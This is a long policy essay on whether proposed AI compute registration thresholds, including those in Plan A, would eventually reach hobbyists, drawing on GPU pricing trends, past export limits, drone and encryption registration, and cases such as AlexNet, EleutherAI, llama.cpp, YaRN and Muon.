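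Thirty-eight RTX 5090s pass the threshold on speed alone. At the launch price they cost $76,000, compared with about $500,000 for 16 H100s. A film-effects studio or a very well-equipped gaming café might own that many. Neither is an intended target, and an explicit exemption for consumer cards would exclude both.

But buyers could exploit an absolute exemption by stockpiling consumer cards for large-scale training. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examined whether China could get around American limits this way. It found that high-end consumer cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and give about three to six times as much theoretical speed for the money. News reports described Chinese workshops adding memory to the cards and rebuilding them for use in data centres. Within ten years, a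 well-funded buyer could gather hundreds of thousands or millions of the cards, enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly.

The same study suggests that gaming cards are a poor substitute for data-centre GPUs, which it estimates would be about three times faster at training large models in 2025 and five times faster in 2035. Manufacturers want that gap because it lets them charge businesses more. Nvidia's driver licence forbids the use of many gaming cards in data centres, and the company has deliberately limited the AI performance of some of them.

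Three top gaming cards together have more theoretical speed than an H100. Astral Codex Ten says it would be punishing to combine hundreds of small chips to equal one H100, which may be right about phones and laptops but gives the wrong impression of these cards. The barrier to a large run is getting many cards to work together, which some developers are trying to do. Backlist's *Pluralis is training an open model on consumer GPUs* describes a coordinated run across several kinds of card, including the 4090 and 5090. The volunteers' machines probably wouldn't count as a cluster, but the run's total compute could still cross a training threshold.

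A second line based on memory, as Rahman suggests, could also cover home computers. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a treaty that set the line at the memory of 16 H100s would put it at 1,280. In 2025 Apple began selling a desktop computer, the Mac Studio, with up to 512 gigabytes that its graphics processor can use. Three with the maximum memory would have 1,536 gigabytes and cross the line, even though each has well under a tenth of an H100's speed. People buy these machines to run open-weight models at home, and they are far too slow for a large training run.

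A server with eight of AMD's MI300X chips would also cross the memory threshold. It has 1,536 gigabytes of memory and the speed of about 11 H100s. Including it is arguably right, because it is a serious training machine that the speed threshold misses. Requiring a cluster to pass both a memory threshold and some minimum speed would solve the problem with the Macs. A rule that counted ordinary system memory would be much worse, since many database servers already have more than a terabyte.

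Machines marketed for AI at home will make the classification harder still. Nvidia sells a desk-side computer, the DGX Station, built around one of its data-centre chips. A technical committee would very likely classify that as an AI chip, and on engineering grounds it would be right. The machine's owner, much like the buyer of a second-hand H100, would then fall below any cluster threshold but inside a registry that tracks individual chips.

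### Cheaper chips

Astral Codex Ten gives 30% a year as the rate at which the price of AI computing falls. If that continues, the $500,000 that bought MIRI's 16 H100s in 2025 becomes about $171,000 after three years and $84,000 after five. After eleven years it is a little under $10,000:

$500,000 × 0.7^11 ≈ $9,900

That is the price of a good home workstation or a used car, so a cluster threshold fixed at 16 H100-equivalents would then apply to private individuals.

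Electricity needs might keep hobbyists below the thresholds for a while longer than price does. Sixteen H100s are rated at 11,200 watts, while a standard American wall socket supplies about 1,800, which is too little even for four RTX 5090s. The newer B200 uses about 440 watts per H100-equivalent instead of 700, so an equivalent cluster would need roughly 7,000 watts before cooling, which a charging circuit for an electric car can already supply.

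Better algorithms have the opposite effect on a threshold meant to track danger. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the threshold for a training ban must drop from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years to stop equally capable models. Scharre estimated in March 2024 that algorithms double in efficiency every eight to nine months, or improve 2.5-fold to 2.8-fold a year. At that slightly slower rate, the same drop would take 4.4 to 5 years.

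Scharre also combines the two trends and estimates that the cost of training a model of any given capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year. Algorithms improve about 2.7-fold a year, so hardware must account for the remaining factor of 1.5, which means prices fall by about a third every year. That is roughly consistent with the 30% above. At the combined rate, a model that cost $100 million to train in 2023 would cost $100,000 in 2028, which a university group could pay out of a grant.

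The next table uses the 30% and threefold rates to estimate when two buyers, one spending $500,000 on chips and the other $10,000, would reach each training line. The estimates start from the H100's 2025 price and assume that both buyers train for 100 days at 30% of peak performance. In the columns headed "lowered", the authority divides the line by three each year.

| Line in 2025 (FLOP) | $500,000, fixed line | $500,000, lowered | $10,000, fixed line | $10,000, lowered |
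|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Already over | Already over | 7 years | Under 2 years |
| 10^23 | 2.5 years | Under 1 year | 13 years | 3 years |
| 10^24 | 9 years | 2 years | 20 years | 5 years |
| 10^25 | 15 years | 4 years | 26 years | 6.5 years |
| 10^26 | 22 years | 5 years | 33 years | 8 years |

The table is more useful for comparing columns than for forecasting, because no price trend is reliable enough to support the entries in the 20s and 30s. A fixed threshold of 10^26 would not affect hobbyists for a generation. If the threshold were lowered in step with algorithmic progress, it would reach a $10,000 machine in about 2033. It would reach a hobbyist who bought gaming cards about a year earlier, assuming the cards keep their current price advantage.

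Hobbyists have reason to worry that even a high threshold could eventually reach them. Cheaper hardware is part of the reason, but the larger risk is that a regulator will keep lowering the threshold so that it continues to serve its purpose.

An authority might not lower the threshold, for two reasons. First, hobbyists benefit from better algorithms only if they can get them. Scharre notes that some leading laboratories have begun to withhold details of their best models, and expects capabilities to spread more slowly if that continues. Slower spread would give an authority less reason to lower the threshold.

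Second, an authority has to handle the paperwork. Epoch AI projected how many models would exceed various compute thresholds, and concluded that regulators must either deal with a large number of them or raise the threshold over time. Its counts probably become too low as a threshold falls behind the frontier, because smaller models are less likely to be notable or well documented. The uncounted models would include much of the work by students and volunteers.

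Either principle could be described as keeping the threshold up to date, but the two would lead to very different thresholds. On Scharre's figures, the computation used for the largest models doubles every seven months. A threshold that started at 10^26 and followed the frontier would be about 380 times higher after five years, near 4 × 10^28, and would apply to a few giant companies. If it held capability constant instead, it would be about 130 times lower, below 10^24, where OLMo 2 was in 2025.

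Someone who wants registration mainly to know what the leading companies are doing should prefer a threshold that rises over time. Someone who thinks a certain level of capability is dangerous in anyone's hands can't accept that, because models with that capability would fall below the threshold as it rose. I don't see a compromise on the number that satisfies both, but a rule could at least state which of the two purposes it serves.

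### Plan A and ordinary computers

Plan A is the only one of these proposals that works out what to do when consumer hardware becomes powerful enough to matter. By its figures, one frontier run would need 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, and a doubling of production would trigger action. Both figures may still change, since corrections were appearing as late as September 2026, according to Timewell, a Japanese company that has published a guide to the scenario.

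Governments could combine the plan's two measures, tradable production permits and redesigned chips, by capping only chips that haven't been redesigned. Astral Codex Ten expects the cap to be brief, holding demand at about its 2034 level until manufacturers have the new designs ready. If the economy doesn't take off, governments might never need either measure, because the computing power of consumer devices is growing much more slowly than that of AI chips.

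The trigger looks cautious in one way, because even with twice as many devices, a secret project would still need 2.5 to 5% of them. That is hundreds of millions of phones and laptops, and it's hard to imagine anyone assembling that many unnoticed.

In another way it looks too relaxed, because it is based on production, and the larger change may come from algorithms. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, the computation needed for a model of fixed capability falls 81-fold in four years. If those improvements also worked on ordinary devices, the 5 to 10% would become roughly 0.06 to 0.12% with no increase in laptop production. Plan A would require companies to publish their algorithms, so these gains would be available to everybody. The plan's supporters can reply that the frontier would have advanced by then, and that an old model is less dangerous in a world with better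 defences. That is a fair reply, but the case for the plan then depends mostly on those defences rather than on the 5 to 10% figure.

I am also doubtful about the redesigned chips. Graphics and AI both rely on the same kind of arithmetic, and modern games use small AI models to sharpen their images, so a chip that couldn't do this arithmetic would be a bad graphics chip. A designer could instead restrict memory or the speed of the links between chips, or make the chip slow down when it detects training. Nvidia tried something similar to this last option in 2021, when it sold gaming cards that detected cryptocurrency mining and halved its speed. By May 2022, mining software could fully bypass the limit. A restriction built into the silicon would be harder to remove, and it would only have to stop large projects, not every determined owner. Still, home hobbyists, with one or two cards and no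 engineering team, would be the least able to get round it.

### Earlier limits on fast computers

Governments have set fixed limits on computer speed before, and consumer products have overtaken them.

Around 1999 the United States restricted exports of computers above 2,000 million theoretical operations per second to some fifty countries, including China and Russia. Officials meant the limit to cover powerful workstations and supercomputers. Then Apple released the Power Mac G4, a desktop machine that exceeded the limit, and advertised it as a supercomputer. The government was already raising the threshold, but the law then required a 180-day congressional review before each increase took effect. Further increases brought the limit to 190,000 million operations per second by early 2002.

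That is a 95-fold increase in under three years, far faster than computers were improving. The government had largely given up trying to control machines that anyone could buy in a shop.

The second case dates from October 2023, when the Commerce Department tightened its limits on AI chips and set one of them at a Total Processing Performance of 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, then its fastest gaming card, performs about 660 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 5,280 (660 × 8). The rule was meant for data centres but also covered the gaming card, so Nvidia designed a slower version for China. The company did the same in 2025 when the 5090 came out with a score of about 6,700.

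According to IAPS, the department lets exporters of high-end gaming cards use a special licence exception, at officials' discretion, because the cards are not "designed or marketed for use in data centers". The study advised keeping that distinction for now, since chip designers can get around any precise technical definition. But it also advised refusing the exception for any future gaming card that turned out to be highly suitable for large AI jobs. That seems a likely way for a consumer product to lose its exemption.

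In an opinion piece, *Two thoughts on the Future of AI Regulation, Part 2*, Muffett expects a future law to limit computing power at home, with registration and a tax for anyone who has more. He recalls that less than 25 years before he wrote, governments treated games consoles as supercomputers for export purposes. That history only partly supports his prediction, because the console rules applied to exports and players did not have to register anything. But the officials' worry was less silly than he makes it sound. A reader commenting under the post remembers that Arjen Lenstra, a mathematician in Lausanne, built a working supercomputer out of PlayStation 3 consoles.

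The record is mildly reassuring for anyone worried about a registration threshold, since officials repeatedly raised one limit and made an exception to the other. I'd put less weight on this than supporters of registration might like. The pressure to loosen those limits came from companies with export sales at stake, and nobody in 2000 believed that better software would soon make an ordinary desktop as dangerous as a supercomputer. Some people do believe this about AI, which gives them a reason to resist raising a threshold.

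Delays in raising the threshold also matter more for registration than for export controls. Apple lost some sales abroad while it waited for the export limit to rise. If a domestic registration threshold fell behind in the same way, it would apply to people who had bought an ordinary computer and had no idea they were supposed to declare it.

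## What registration would cost a hobbyist or small project

If a registration threshold weren't raised as hardware improved, and ordinary buyers had to register, the burden on them would depend mostly on the requirements that came with registration. No registration rule in force covers private owners of chips, so nobody has measured how much of a burden one would be. The nearest evidence comes from other hobbies that require government registration, especially flying drones.

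### What an owner would have to do

Before filing anything, owners have to find out whether the rule applies to them. Drone owners can do this by weighing the drone, but computer owners might need to know their machine's Total Processing Performance, its network speed and, under some proposals, its memory.

People also miss rules because they never hear of them. John Taylor, a model-aircraft hobbyist near Washington, D.C., tried to challenge a flight restriction that the US aviation regulator had published in September 2015. He learned of it only from a later publicity campaign and filed more than two months after the 60-day deadline. The court dismissed that part of his case. Judge Kavanaugh (2017) explained in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta* that publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, counts as notice. Someone who buys an old server online is no more likely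 than Taylor to read the Federal Register.

Filing would probably be the smallest burden, since a basic form would require little more than a name, an address, a serial number and a fee. Keeping the record correct would take longer, because hobbyists swap graphics cards, lend machines and move house, and under a strict registry they would have to report all of these.

Hobbyists would have to register their home address, where a company would give its office address. Some contributors to open projects work under pseudonyms, and they would have to trust the authority to protect their real names. An American official generally needs consent or a warrant to enter a home, so the government would either struggle to inspect hobbyists' chips or have to make consent to inspection a condition of owning one.

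If owners need permission to resell a chip, it loses value while they wait. If the price of computing falls by 30% a year, a three-month wait reduces a chip's value by about 8.5%, or $850 on a $10,000 card. US licences for selling certain advanced chips to China already restrict resale and require the licensee to document downstream users, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The user must also have a plan for physically protecting the chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. If a government applied the same terms to domestic sales, the owner of a single card would have to write such a plan, just as a data centre operator does for thousands of chips.

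Penalties can deter people even when officials rarely impose them. Under the drone rule, owners who failed to register faced fines and up to three years in prison. A prosecutor would be very unlikely to seek those penalties for an honest mistake. A company can pay a lawyer to assess that risk, but a beginner has no easy way of knowing how small it is.

Sellers and cloud companies could also decide that small customers aren't worth the trouble. Suppose an identity check costs a cloud provider $50, though an automated check of a passport or payment card should cost far less. A student who rents one H100 for eight hours at $5.60 an hour pays about $45, which doesn't cover the check. A company that rents a thousand for a month pays about $4 million. The provider might respond by setting a minimum order or turning away anyone whose documents a person would have to read. Providers would have much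 more reason to refuse small customers if the rule made them trace who ultimately owned or funded each one.

### Why fixed costs weigh most on small machines

Learning the rule and filing the first form take about as long for one chip as for sixteen. Suppose this takes fifteen hours, worth $60 each, and the fee is $100. The $1,000 total is an illustration, not an estimate, but it shows how the burden varies with the size of the machine. The last two columns assume the same computing power gets 30% cheaper each year while the paperwork stays the same.

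| Machine | Price now | $1,000 as a share | Price in three years | $1,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home workstation | $6,000 | 17% | $2,060 | 49% |
| One H100, new | $40,000 | 2.5% | $13,700 | 7% |
| Sixteen H100s | $500,000 | 0.2% | $171,500 | 0.6% |
| 758 H100s | $24 million | 0.004% | $8.2 million | 0.01% |

Fixed costs therefore become a larger share of the total as hardware gets cheaper. If registration updates took another $200 of the workstation owner's time each year, the total cost of registration would reach a third of the purchase price after five years.

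Even with registration, the buyer's total cost still falls over time. A $6,000 workstation would cost about $5,000 after six months, and $1,000 of paperwork would bring the total back to $6,000. In effect, registration sets the hobbyist back by half a year. That may be tolerable for someone already committed to a project, but it is a lot to ask of someone who only wants to find out whether the work is interesting.

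Some burdens grow with the amount of hardware. Reporting every chip takes longer for an owner of 50,000, and the 5% deposit in the OHGOOD proposal would rise with the price. The largest developers also have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, which no proposal requires of hobbyists. A registration system can therefore burden large companies far more in total and still discourage mainly small participants.

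The fixed cost also depends on how the registry is designed. A form with a $5 fee that takes ten minutes to fill out would cost the workstation owner about $15 by the same calculation, or 0.25% of the workstation's price. The US drone registry began with a similar form.

### Ten years of drone registration

The Federal Aviation Administration has run an online register of recreational drone owners since 21 December 2015. The requirement covers drones and model aircraft weighing from 0.55 to 55 pounds. Owners had to give their names and their physical, mailing and email addresses, pay $5, and mark each aircraft with an identifying number. One registration covered all of an owner's aircraft.

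Taylor challenged this rule as well, and here he won. Congress had forbidden the FAA in 2012 to make any rule about model aircraft, and for decades before that the agency's guidance for hobbyists had been voluntary. The FAA argued that a much older law already required all aircraft to be registered, and that it was only starting to enforce that law against models. The court rejected this argument in May 2017. Kavanaugh wrote that the rule imposed new duties and penalties on people who "previously had no obligation to engage with the FAA". The court did not decide whether the burden was reasonable, and it accepted that the rule might help safety.

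Congress restored the drone registration rule by name in December 2017, in a clause quoted by the drone-law firm Rupprecht Law. The seven months without the rule can't serve as a natural experiment, because hobbyists could legally fly without registering, so a fall in registrations wouldn't have meant a fall in flying.

In 2018 Congress also repealed the 2012 ban. Hobbyists now have to pass a safety test. In March 2024, a little over eight years after introducing the $5 registration form, the agency began fully enforcing a rule that requires drones to broadcast their identity and location. Drones without the equipment may fly only in designated areas. Owners must list the make, model and serial number of each drone with a built-in transmitter in their registration record.

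That history is good evidence for people who expect compute registration to expand. It also shows an agency using an old, general law to reach hobbyists it had previously left alone. Supporters of registration can answer that a drone may collide with an airliner wherever its owner flies it, so regulators had a reason for tracking that wouldn't apply to a chip in a spare room. Officials might reject that distinction if they thought home training had become dangerous enough.

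The figures on participation are harder to read. The FAA gives these monthly averages:

| Year | New hobby owners | Hobby registrations cancelled or expired | New commercial drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6,053 | 16,348 | 10,409 |
| 2024 | 5,810 | 7,750 | 11,300 |
| 2025 | 4,782 | 7,689 | About 10,500 |

New hobby drone registrations fell by 21% in two years, and the number of active hobby registrants fell from about 392,000 in 2024 to 323,000 in 2025. Commercial operators face a stricter rule because they must register each aircraft separately, yet they registered about as many new drones in 2025 as in 2023.

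A critic could cite this as evidence for the fixed-cost argument, since businesses handled the paperwork while hobbyists left. The hobbyists who stayed also own more drones, averaging 4.9 registered aircraft each in the agency's 2025 survey, up from 3.8 a year earlier. That would be expected if the rules put off casual flyers first, but also if drones were going out of fashion, since casual owners are the first to leave any hobby that does.

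The agency suggests that many people bought drones during the pandemic and have since lost interest, or that hobbyists now prefer other pastimes. The timing supports the first explanation, since registrations last three years and those made in 2020 came up for renewal in 2023, when cancellations and expirations peaked. The agency doesn't blame registration. The duty to register didn't change between 2023 and 2025, so it can't easily account for a change over those years. Enforcement of location broadcasting, which began in 2024, might account for some of it, but the figures can't separate that effect from fading interest.

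Recreational drone registrations since the scheme began had passed 1.66 million by the end of 2025. A hobby can clearly reach that size under a cheap, simple registration duty. But the register doesn't show how many people flew without signing up, or how many never bought a drone because of the rule.

Drone registration is comparable to registering home computers because it covers individuals who own inexpensive equipment. But drones are easier to monitor, since people fly them outdoors, where a neighbour or police officer can see them, while a graphics card gives no outward sign of what it is doing. To make hobbyists comply with a chip registry, a government would have to rely more on sales records or on looking inside homes.

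Manufacturers also adapted to the weight limit by selling popular drones that weigh 249 grams, just below it. Chip makers have likewise sold chips that fall just below export limits. Such products help hobbyists as long as the limit doesn't change, but they give regulators a reason to lower it.

### Amateur radio, encryption and licensed trades

Amateur radio is a test case for what happens when a government removes a barrier. Americans need a licence to transmit on the amateur bands, and for decades they had to pass a Morse code test to get one. The Federal Communications Commission dropped Morse for the entry-level licence in 1991 and for all the others in February 2007. The number of licensed amateurs then rose 12%, from about 655,000 to about 735,000 by the end of 2015, while the US population grew by 6% or 7%.

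This is a modest increase, and very cheap imported handheld radios arrived in the same years. Beginners had been able to start without Morse since 1991, so the 2007 change mainly gave existing operators easier access to more frequencies. At most, the increase shows that dropping a difficult skill test may bring in some people. Giving a name and a serial number is a much smaller barrier, so requiring it should have a smaller effect.

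The rules on open-source encryption are closer in kind to compute registration, because they applied to people who write software and give it away. During the 1990s, these developers needed an export licence to publish strong encryption code online. From January 2000, the US government let them publish it if they emailed officials a copy of the code or its web address. They didn't have to pay a fee or wait for approval. Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, had kept its encryption software on servers outside the United States until 2002, when it moved the software into its main collection.

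Free encryption software flourished while developers had to notify the government by email, which is the best evidence that a light declaration needn't harm open projects. But developers were relieved to send the email because it replaced something much worse, whereas a chip registry would impose a duty where none exists. A registry would also describe private property in people's homes, while the emails described code that was already public. In March 2021, after 21 years, the Commerce Department dropped the email requirement for most open-source encryption code but kept it for non-standard methods.

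Occupational licensing has the largest research literature, and the results conflict. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung's *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?* (2019) compared areas on either side of US state borders and estimated that a licence requirement reduces the number of people working in an occupation by 17% to 27% on average. But Beth Redbird's *The New Closed Shop?* (2017), which used about thirty years of data, found that licensing neither limited competition nor raised wages. Redbird argued that formal rules could help outsiders enter an occupation, because they replaced personal connections with published requirements.

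Neither result transfers well to chip registration. A hairdresser's licence can take a year of training, and it protects the holder's income from unlicensed competitors. A hobbyist gets no such reward for registering a chip and so has less reason to put up with the paperwork, but there is also far less of it. Redbird's point may still apply in a small way, because a student who could show a registration might find it easier to rent hardware from a nervous provider than one who had to persuade the provider personally.

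### Alexander's defence of Plan A

In his July 2026 defence of Plan A's chip rules, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and worked on the plan, separates direct costs from indirect ones. Direct costs come from the restriction itself, as when a ban on cocaine stops people who enjoy it from getting it. Indirect costs come from enforcement, and for cocaine they included unannounced police raids, drug-sniffing dogs at airports and the growth of Mexican cartels.

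He expects the direct cost of Plan A to be a small rise in chip prices, which the falling price of computing would soon offset, in about a month if the rise were 3%. On indirect costs, he asks why paperwork for chip factories and giant data centres should lead to a police state when similar paperwork in other industries hasn't.

His main comparison is with controlled medicines. Pharmacies record each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult, in addition to the registration and inspections described earlier. He argues that these rules haven't stopped drug companies from developing new versions of the regulated stimulants, though he thinks little of most of those versions. AI chip factories should be easier for governments to supervise than Xanax factories, because there are fewer of them and larger companies own them.

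His estimate that chip making would move from the 50th to the 95th percentile for annoying regulation is based on three guesses. One of them, from the AI model Claude Fable, was a move from the 60th to the 97th. All three are about the chip industry as a whole, not what a person with one GPU would have to do.

Comparing AI chips to medicines, Alexander treats the buyer of chips as a pharmacy, which has to register and accept inspections. The comparison fits Google, his example of a buyer. But a private person who bought an H100 would have the same duties, even though someone with a single chip is more like a patient collecting a prescription.

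He also argues, independently of the comparison, that governments already watch ordinary life closely. His bank knows who sold him a $9.99 sandwich and would alert the authorities if the seller were Iranian. OpenAI staff debated whether to report a user's violent conversations to the police months before that user killed eight people in Canada. He argues that people who accept this have no good reason to treat secure data centres as the beginning of tyranny.

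The other argument is that nobody expects governments to adopt Plan A soon. In the plan's own scenario, they do so only around 2029, once the danger has become obvious. Until then, its supporters want only low-risk, reversible steps. That is less reassuring about a chip registry than about the full plan, because a registry is one of the first steps a government would take.

### Replies from owners of home servers

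People who run servers at home mostly accept that Plan A wouldn't affect their phones or laptops. They worry about retired data-centre equipment, which becomes affordable a few years after companies replace it. For some, it is the only way to own a powerful machine, and a home computer built from old server parts can stay useful for a decade. Alexander says that a device costing less than an H100 doesn't contain a covered chip. That is true of new devices, but used H100s get cheaper every year and would still be covered.

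Some hobbyist GPU owners would accept registration if the threshold stayed above anything they could run from a household socket. A standard American socket can supply two H100s but not three. These owners object most to a fixed threshold that ordinary hardware will eventually exceed, and to chips whose makers restrict what owners may compute.

Alexander's sandwich example doesn't persuade them, because many already consider financial monitoring a serious mistake and see no reason to repeat it. Some of them also avoid the monitoring he describes by running open-weight models at home. A person who dislikes having OpenAI's staff read their conversations can currently switch to one of these models. Plan A would let them keep their old models but end the supply of new ones, so this alternative would fall further behind the monitored services every year.

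They add that an open alternative also protects people who never use it. Few people run Linux on their desktops, yet Microsoft has to keep Windows better than a free rival. Similarly, an AI company may hesitate to sell its users' conversations if those users can switch to an open model that is six months behind. If that is right, counting only the hobbyists who give up would understate the harm from added friction. The effect is real for software but hard to measure for AI, since the most capable open models already need hardware that few people own.

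Supporters reply that very few people would lose anything they care about, and that their convenience can't outweigh a serious risk to everyone's life. This argument works if restricting home servers reduces that risk. Under Plan A, the restriction would reduce it only slightly, since the plan already allows for some missing chips. The inconvenience to hobbyists is therefore a good reason to leave individual owners out, but a weak argument against supervising large data centres.

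### The fear of wider state control

Other critics worry less about paperwork than about what a government could later do with the system. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi sets out and answers the objections of Ramez Naam, who says the plan violates at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. Naam grants that the plan's supporters want to prevent authoritarian rule, but he thinks their proposals would bring it about. He would prefer more transparency and independent audits of AI companies.

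Monitoring AI chips could intrude on users more than the nuclear controls that supporters often compare it to. A government can control uranium without watching anyone who uses the electricity, because the controls stop at the power station. AI chips are general-purpose, so an inspector checking that a chip isn't doing something forbidden has to learn something about what it is doing, and therefore about the people using it. This is a strong objection to monitoring how people use chips, but a much weaker one to keeping a list of who owns them.

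Critics answer that the list won't stay on its own. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critique of Plan A discussed earlier, points out that governments could adopt the plan without its privacy protections, and expects them to do so. Alexander agrees with much of this. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that a less idealistic government could ban open-weight models, which concentrates power, but skip the rule that makes companies publish their algorithms, which spreads it. One of the plan's authors replied that governments could do the same to every other plan on offer, and asked for a proposal that would stop them.

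That is a fair demand of anyone who accepts that some plan is necessary, but Naam doesn't. He says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of very rapid AI progress with a risk of losing control, which he considers improbable. Zvi observes that most people who equate controls on computing with dictatorship don't expect superintelligence soon. He calls the comparison with the worst governments in history hyperbolic. But he also says that adopting Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence weren't coming before 2050, and that the plan would have real costs even if it were.

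Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, takes a middle position, which Zvi quotes. He sides with the critics if AI is a normal technology and is closer to Plan A if superintelligence is due by 2030, but he doesn't know which is true. Plan A would let any of a few governments shut down everyone's computing, including its own. Buterin considers this less open to abuse than a switch that lets a government cut off people it dislikes while exempting itself.

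He suggests that the two sides agree in advance on events that would make them more open to a slowdown, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25%. Zvi would welcome such a deal but doubts that it would hold, because people have crossed earlier red lines with little hesitation. The idea would clearly appeal to hobbyists, because strict controls would come only after something had happened to justify them. But officials would then have to find the chips quickly, and they could do that much faster if a registry already existed.

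## Whether registration would keep future researchers out of the field

Critics worry that a chip registry could discourage the few hobbyists who would otherwise become researchers. Most hobbyists it put off would take up something else, and AI research would carry on as before. But some people who begin by training small models at home go on to do important research, so discouraging beginners could deprive the field of some of its best people years later, and nobody would know who they were.

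### Where the argument comes from

People tend to make this argument in a sentence or two, as though it were obvious. In *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn uses four short stories about an imaginary regulator to set out several related worries at greater length.

In one story, a company's safety researcher fears that a new model has undiscovered dangerous capabilities, but her manager orders her to work only on its trouble recognising people with facial tattoos, because the rules require it. In another, a small group wants to run a harmless interpretability experiment, which would study what happens inside a model. The regulator again rejects its request for computing time, while approving requests from defence contractors that fit the standard form. In a third, the United States bans links between more than a handful of H100s,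 and some researchers then emigrate to India and Australia. In the last, an unemployed open-source developer remembers a law that banned unlicensed training above a certain number of FLOP.

1a3orn calls the stories archetypes, not predictions, but strongly expects more than one of these patterns to occur if heavy regulation passes. The stories are about refusals, bans and licences, and none describes a duty merely to declare something. The essay also doesn't claim that hobbyists become leading researchers, and its characters already work in the field.

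1a3orn's 2026 critique of Plan A, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, also doesn't argue that registration would keep future researchers out of the field. Its closest argument is that AI science should be open and reproducible because outsiders can't otherwise understand what is going on. In the discussion below the critique, 1a3orn predicts that governments will ban open-weight models much too early and that this will be bad for AI safety.

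*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), published by fast.ai, which offers free deep learning courses, comes closer to addressing this question. It credits open source with huge technological progress through "broad participation and sharing", and warns that rules made in the name of safety could concentrate power. But it discusses participation in general, without identifying who would be missing if participation fell.

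The full argument needs five premises:

1. Many important AI researchers began as hobbyists or open contributors.
2. They began on hardware or training runs that a registration rule would cover.
3. The friction would have put some of them off.
4. Other people would not have done the same work soon afterwards.
5. The loss is greater than the safety the rule would buy.

### Five contributions and the machines behind them

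Supporters of the argument can point to some impressive cases. The table lists the hardware used in five of them and compares each with the thresholds in current and proposed rules.

| Contribution | Hardware | Training compute (FLOP) | Lines it would have crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | Two GTX 580 gaming cards | About 5 × 10^17 | None |
| GPT-J, 2021 | AI chips on loan from Google | 1.4 × 10^22 | MIRI's monitored training (10^22) |
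| llama.cpp, 2023 | One laptop | None, since it runs finished models | None |
| Longer context for LLaMA, 2023 | Small numbers of GPUs | Up to about 10^20 | None |
| Muon, 2024 | Eight rented H100s | About 7 × 10^18 per run | None |

AlexNet was an image-recognition network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Krizhevsky trained it in five or six days on two gaming cards that launched at about $500 each. Together, the cards have about 0.6% of an H100's Total Processing Performance. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI.

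Krizhevsky and Sutskever were graduate students at the University of Toronto, in one of the world's leading neural-network groups, though people often tell this as a story about amateurs because of the gaming cards. The case shows that important work can be done on cheap hardware, but it isn't strong evidence about what hobbyists can do. AlexNet was a large training run for 2012, so a threshold based on the largest runs of that time might have covered it, even though it used only two cards from a computer shop. An exemption for consumer hardware would have protected Krizhevsky better than any particular compute threshold.

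**EleutherAI** fits the argument much better. Its early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Connor Leahy, one of the founders, had tried to replicate OpenAI's GPT-2 as a student in 2019, using free computing time from Google. In 2022 he co-founded the safety company Conjecture. Leo Gao led the work on the Pile, the text collection on which EleutherAI trained GPT-J, and then joined OpenAI, where he has worked on alignment and interpretability. Laboratories valued what these volunteers had done, but it is harder to say whether the same people would have entered the field another way.

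Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, wrote the first version of llama.cpp in an evening in March 2023, about two weeks after Meta released its LLaMA models to researchers. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Gerganov stored the weights at roughly 4 bits each, which reduced this to about 4 gigabytes and let the model run on an ordinary laptop. Within months he had founded a company around the software, and llama.cpp became a standard way to run open models at home.

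Two people posting under pseudonyms found ways to extend the context of LLaMA, which could handle only 2,048 tokens at once. The model marked each token's position by rotating pairs of numbers, some quickly to tell neighbouring words apart and some slowly to track long distances. Beyond 2,048 tokens, the slow pairs reached angles that had not occurred in training, and the model's output became incoherent.

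In June 2023 a user called kaiokendev divided every position by four, which squeezed 8,192 tokens into the familiar range after a little fine-tuning. This also blurred the fast pairs, which the model needs for nearby words. Another user, bloc97, then posted a correction on Reddit. In LLaMA, pair number *i* turns by this angle at position *m*:

angle = m × b^(−2i/d)

Here *b* is 10,000 and *d* is 128, with the pairs numbered from 0 to 63. To stretch the context by a factor *s*, bloc97 multiplied *b* by s^(d/(d−2)). With *s* = 4, *b* becomes about 40,900. The slowest pair then turns at exactly a quarter of its old speed, while the fastest pair's speed doesn't change.

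bloc97 and three co-authors developed the idea into a method called YaRN, which DeepSeek and OpenAI have both used in open-weight models. Bowen Peng, the researcher behind the pseudonym, went on to publish a technique for decentralised training with Diederik Kingma, one of OpenAI's founding team.

**Muon** is an optimiser, the procedure that decides how to change a model's weights after each error. It came out of a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight H100s as fast as possible. A run at the contest's starting time of 45 minutes costs about $34 at $5.60 per chip-hour. In October 2024, Keller Jordan used Muon to cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Ordinary optimisers tend to push a layer's weights hard in a few directions and barely at all in others. Muon evens out the directions, using a few extra matrix multiplications per step.

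Jordan described Muon in a blog post and joined OpenAI around the same time. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon, in a run roughly 400,000 times the size of one contest entry. Jordan was already an experienced machine-learning engineer, so he too is only a partial example of a beginner.

### Would a rule have covered them?

On this evidence, registration would mostly not keep future researchers out of the field. No registration rule in force today would have applied to any of the five, and only GPT-J exceeds a threshold in a published proposal. Even Leahy started with less compute, since OpenAI's own GPT-2 took about 10^21 FLOP. By the time EleutherAI reached 10^22, its members had a project, colleagues and determination, so a registration form would have been less likely to stop them than to stop someone working alone on a first weekend.

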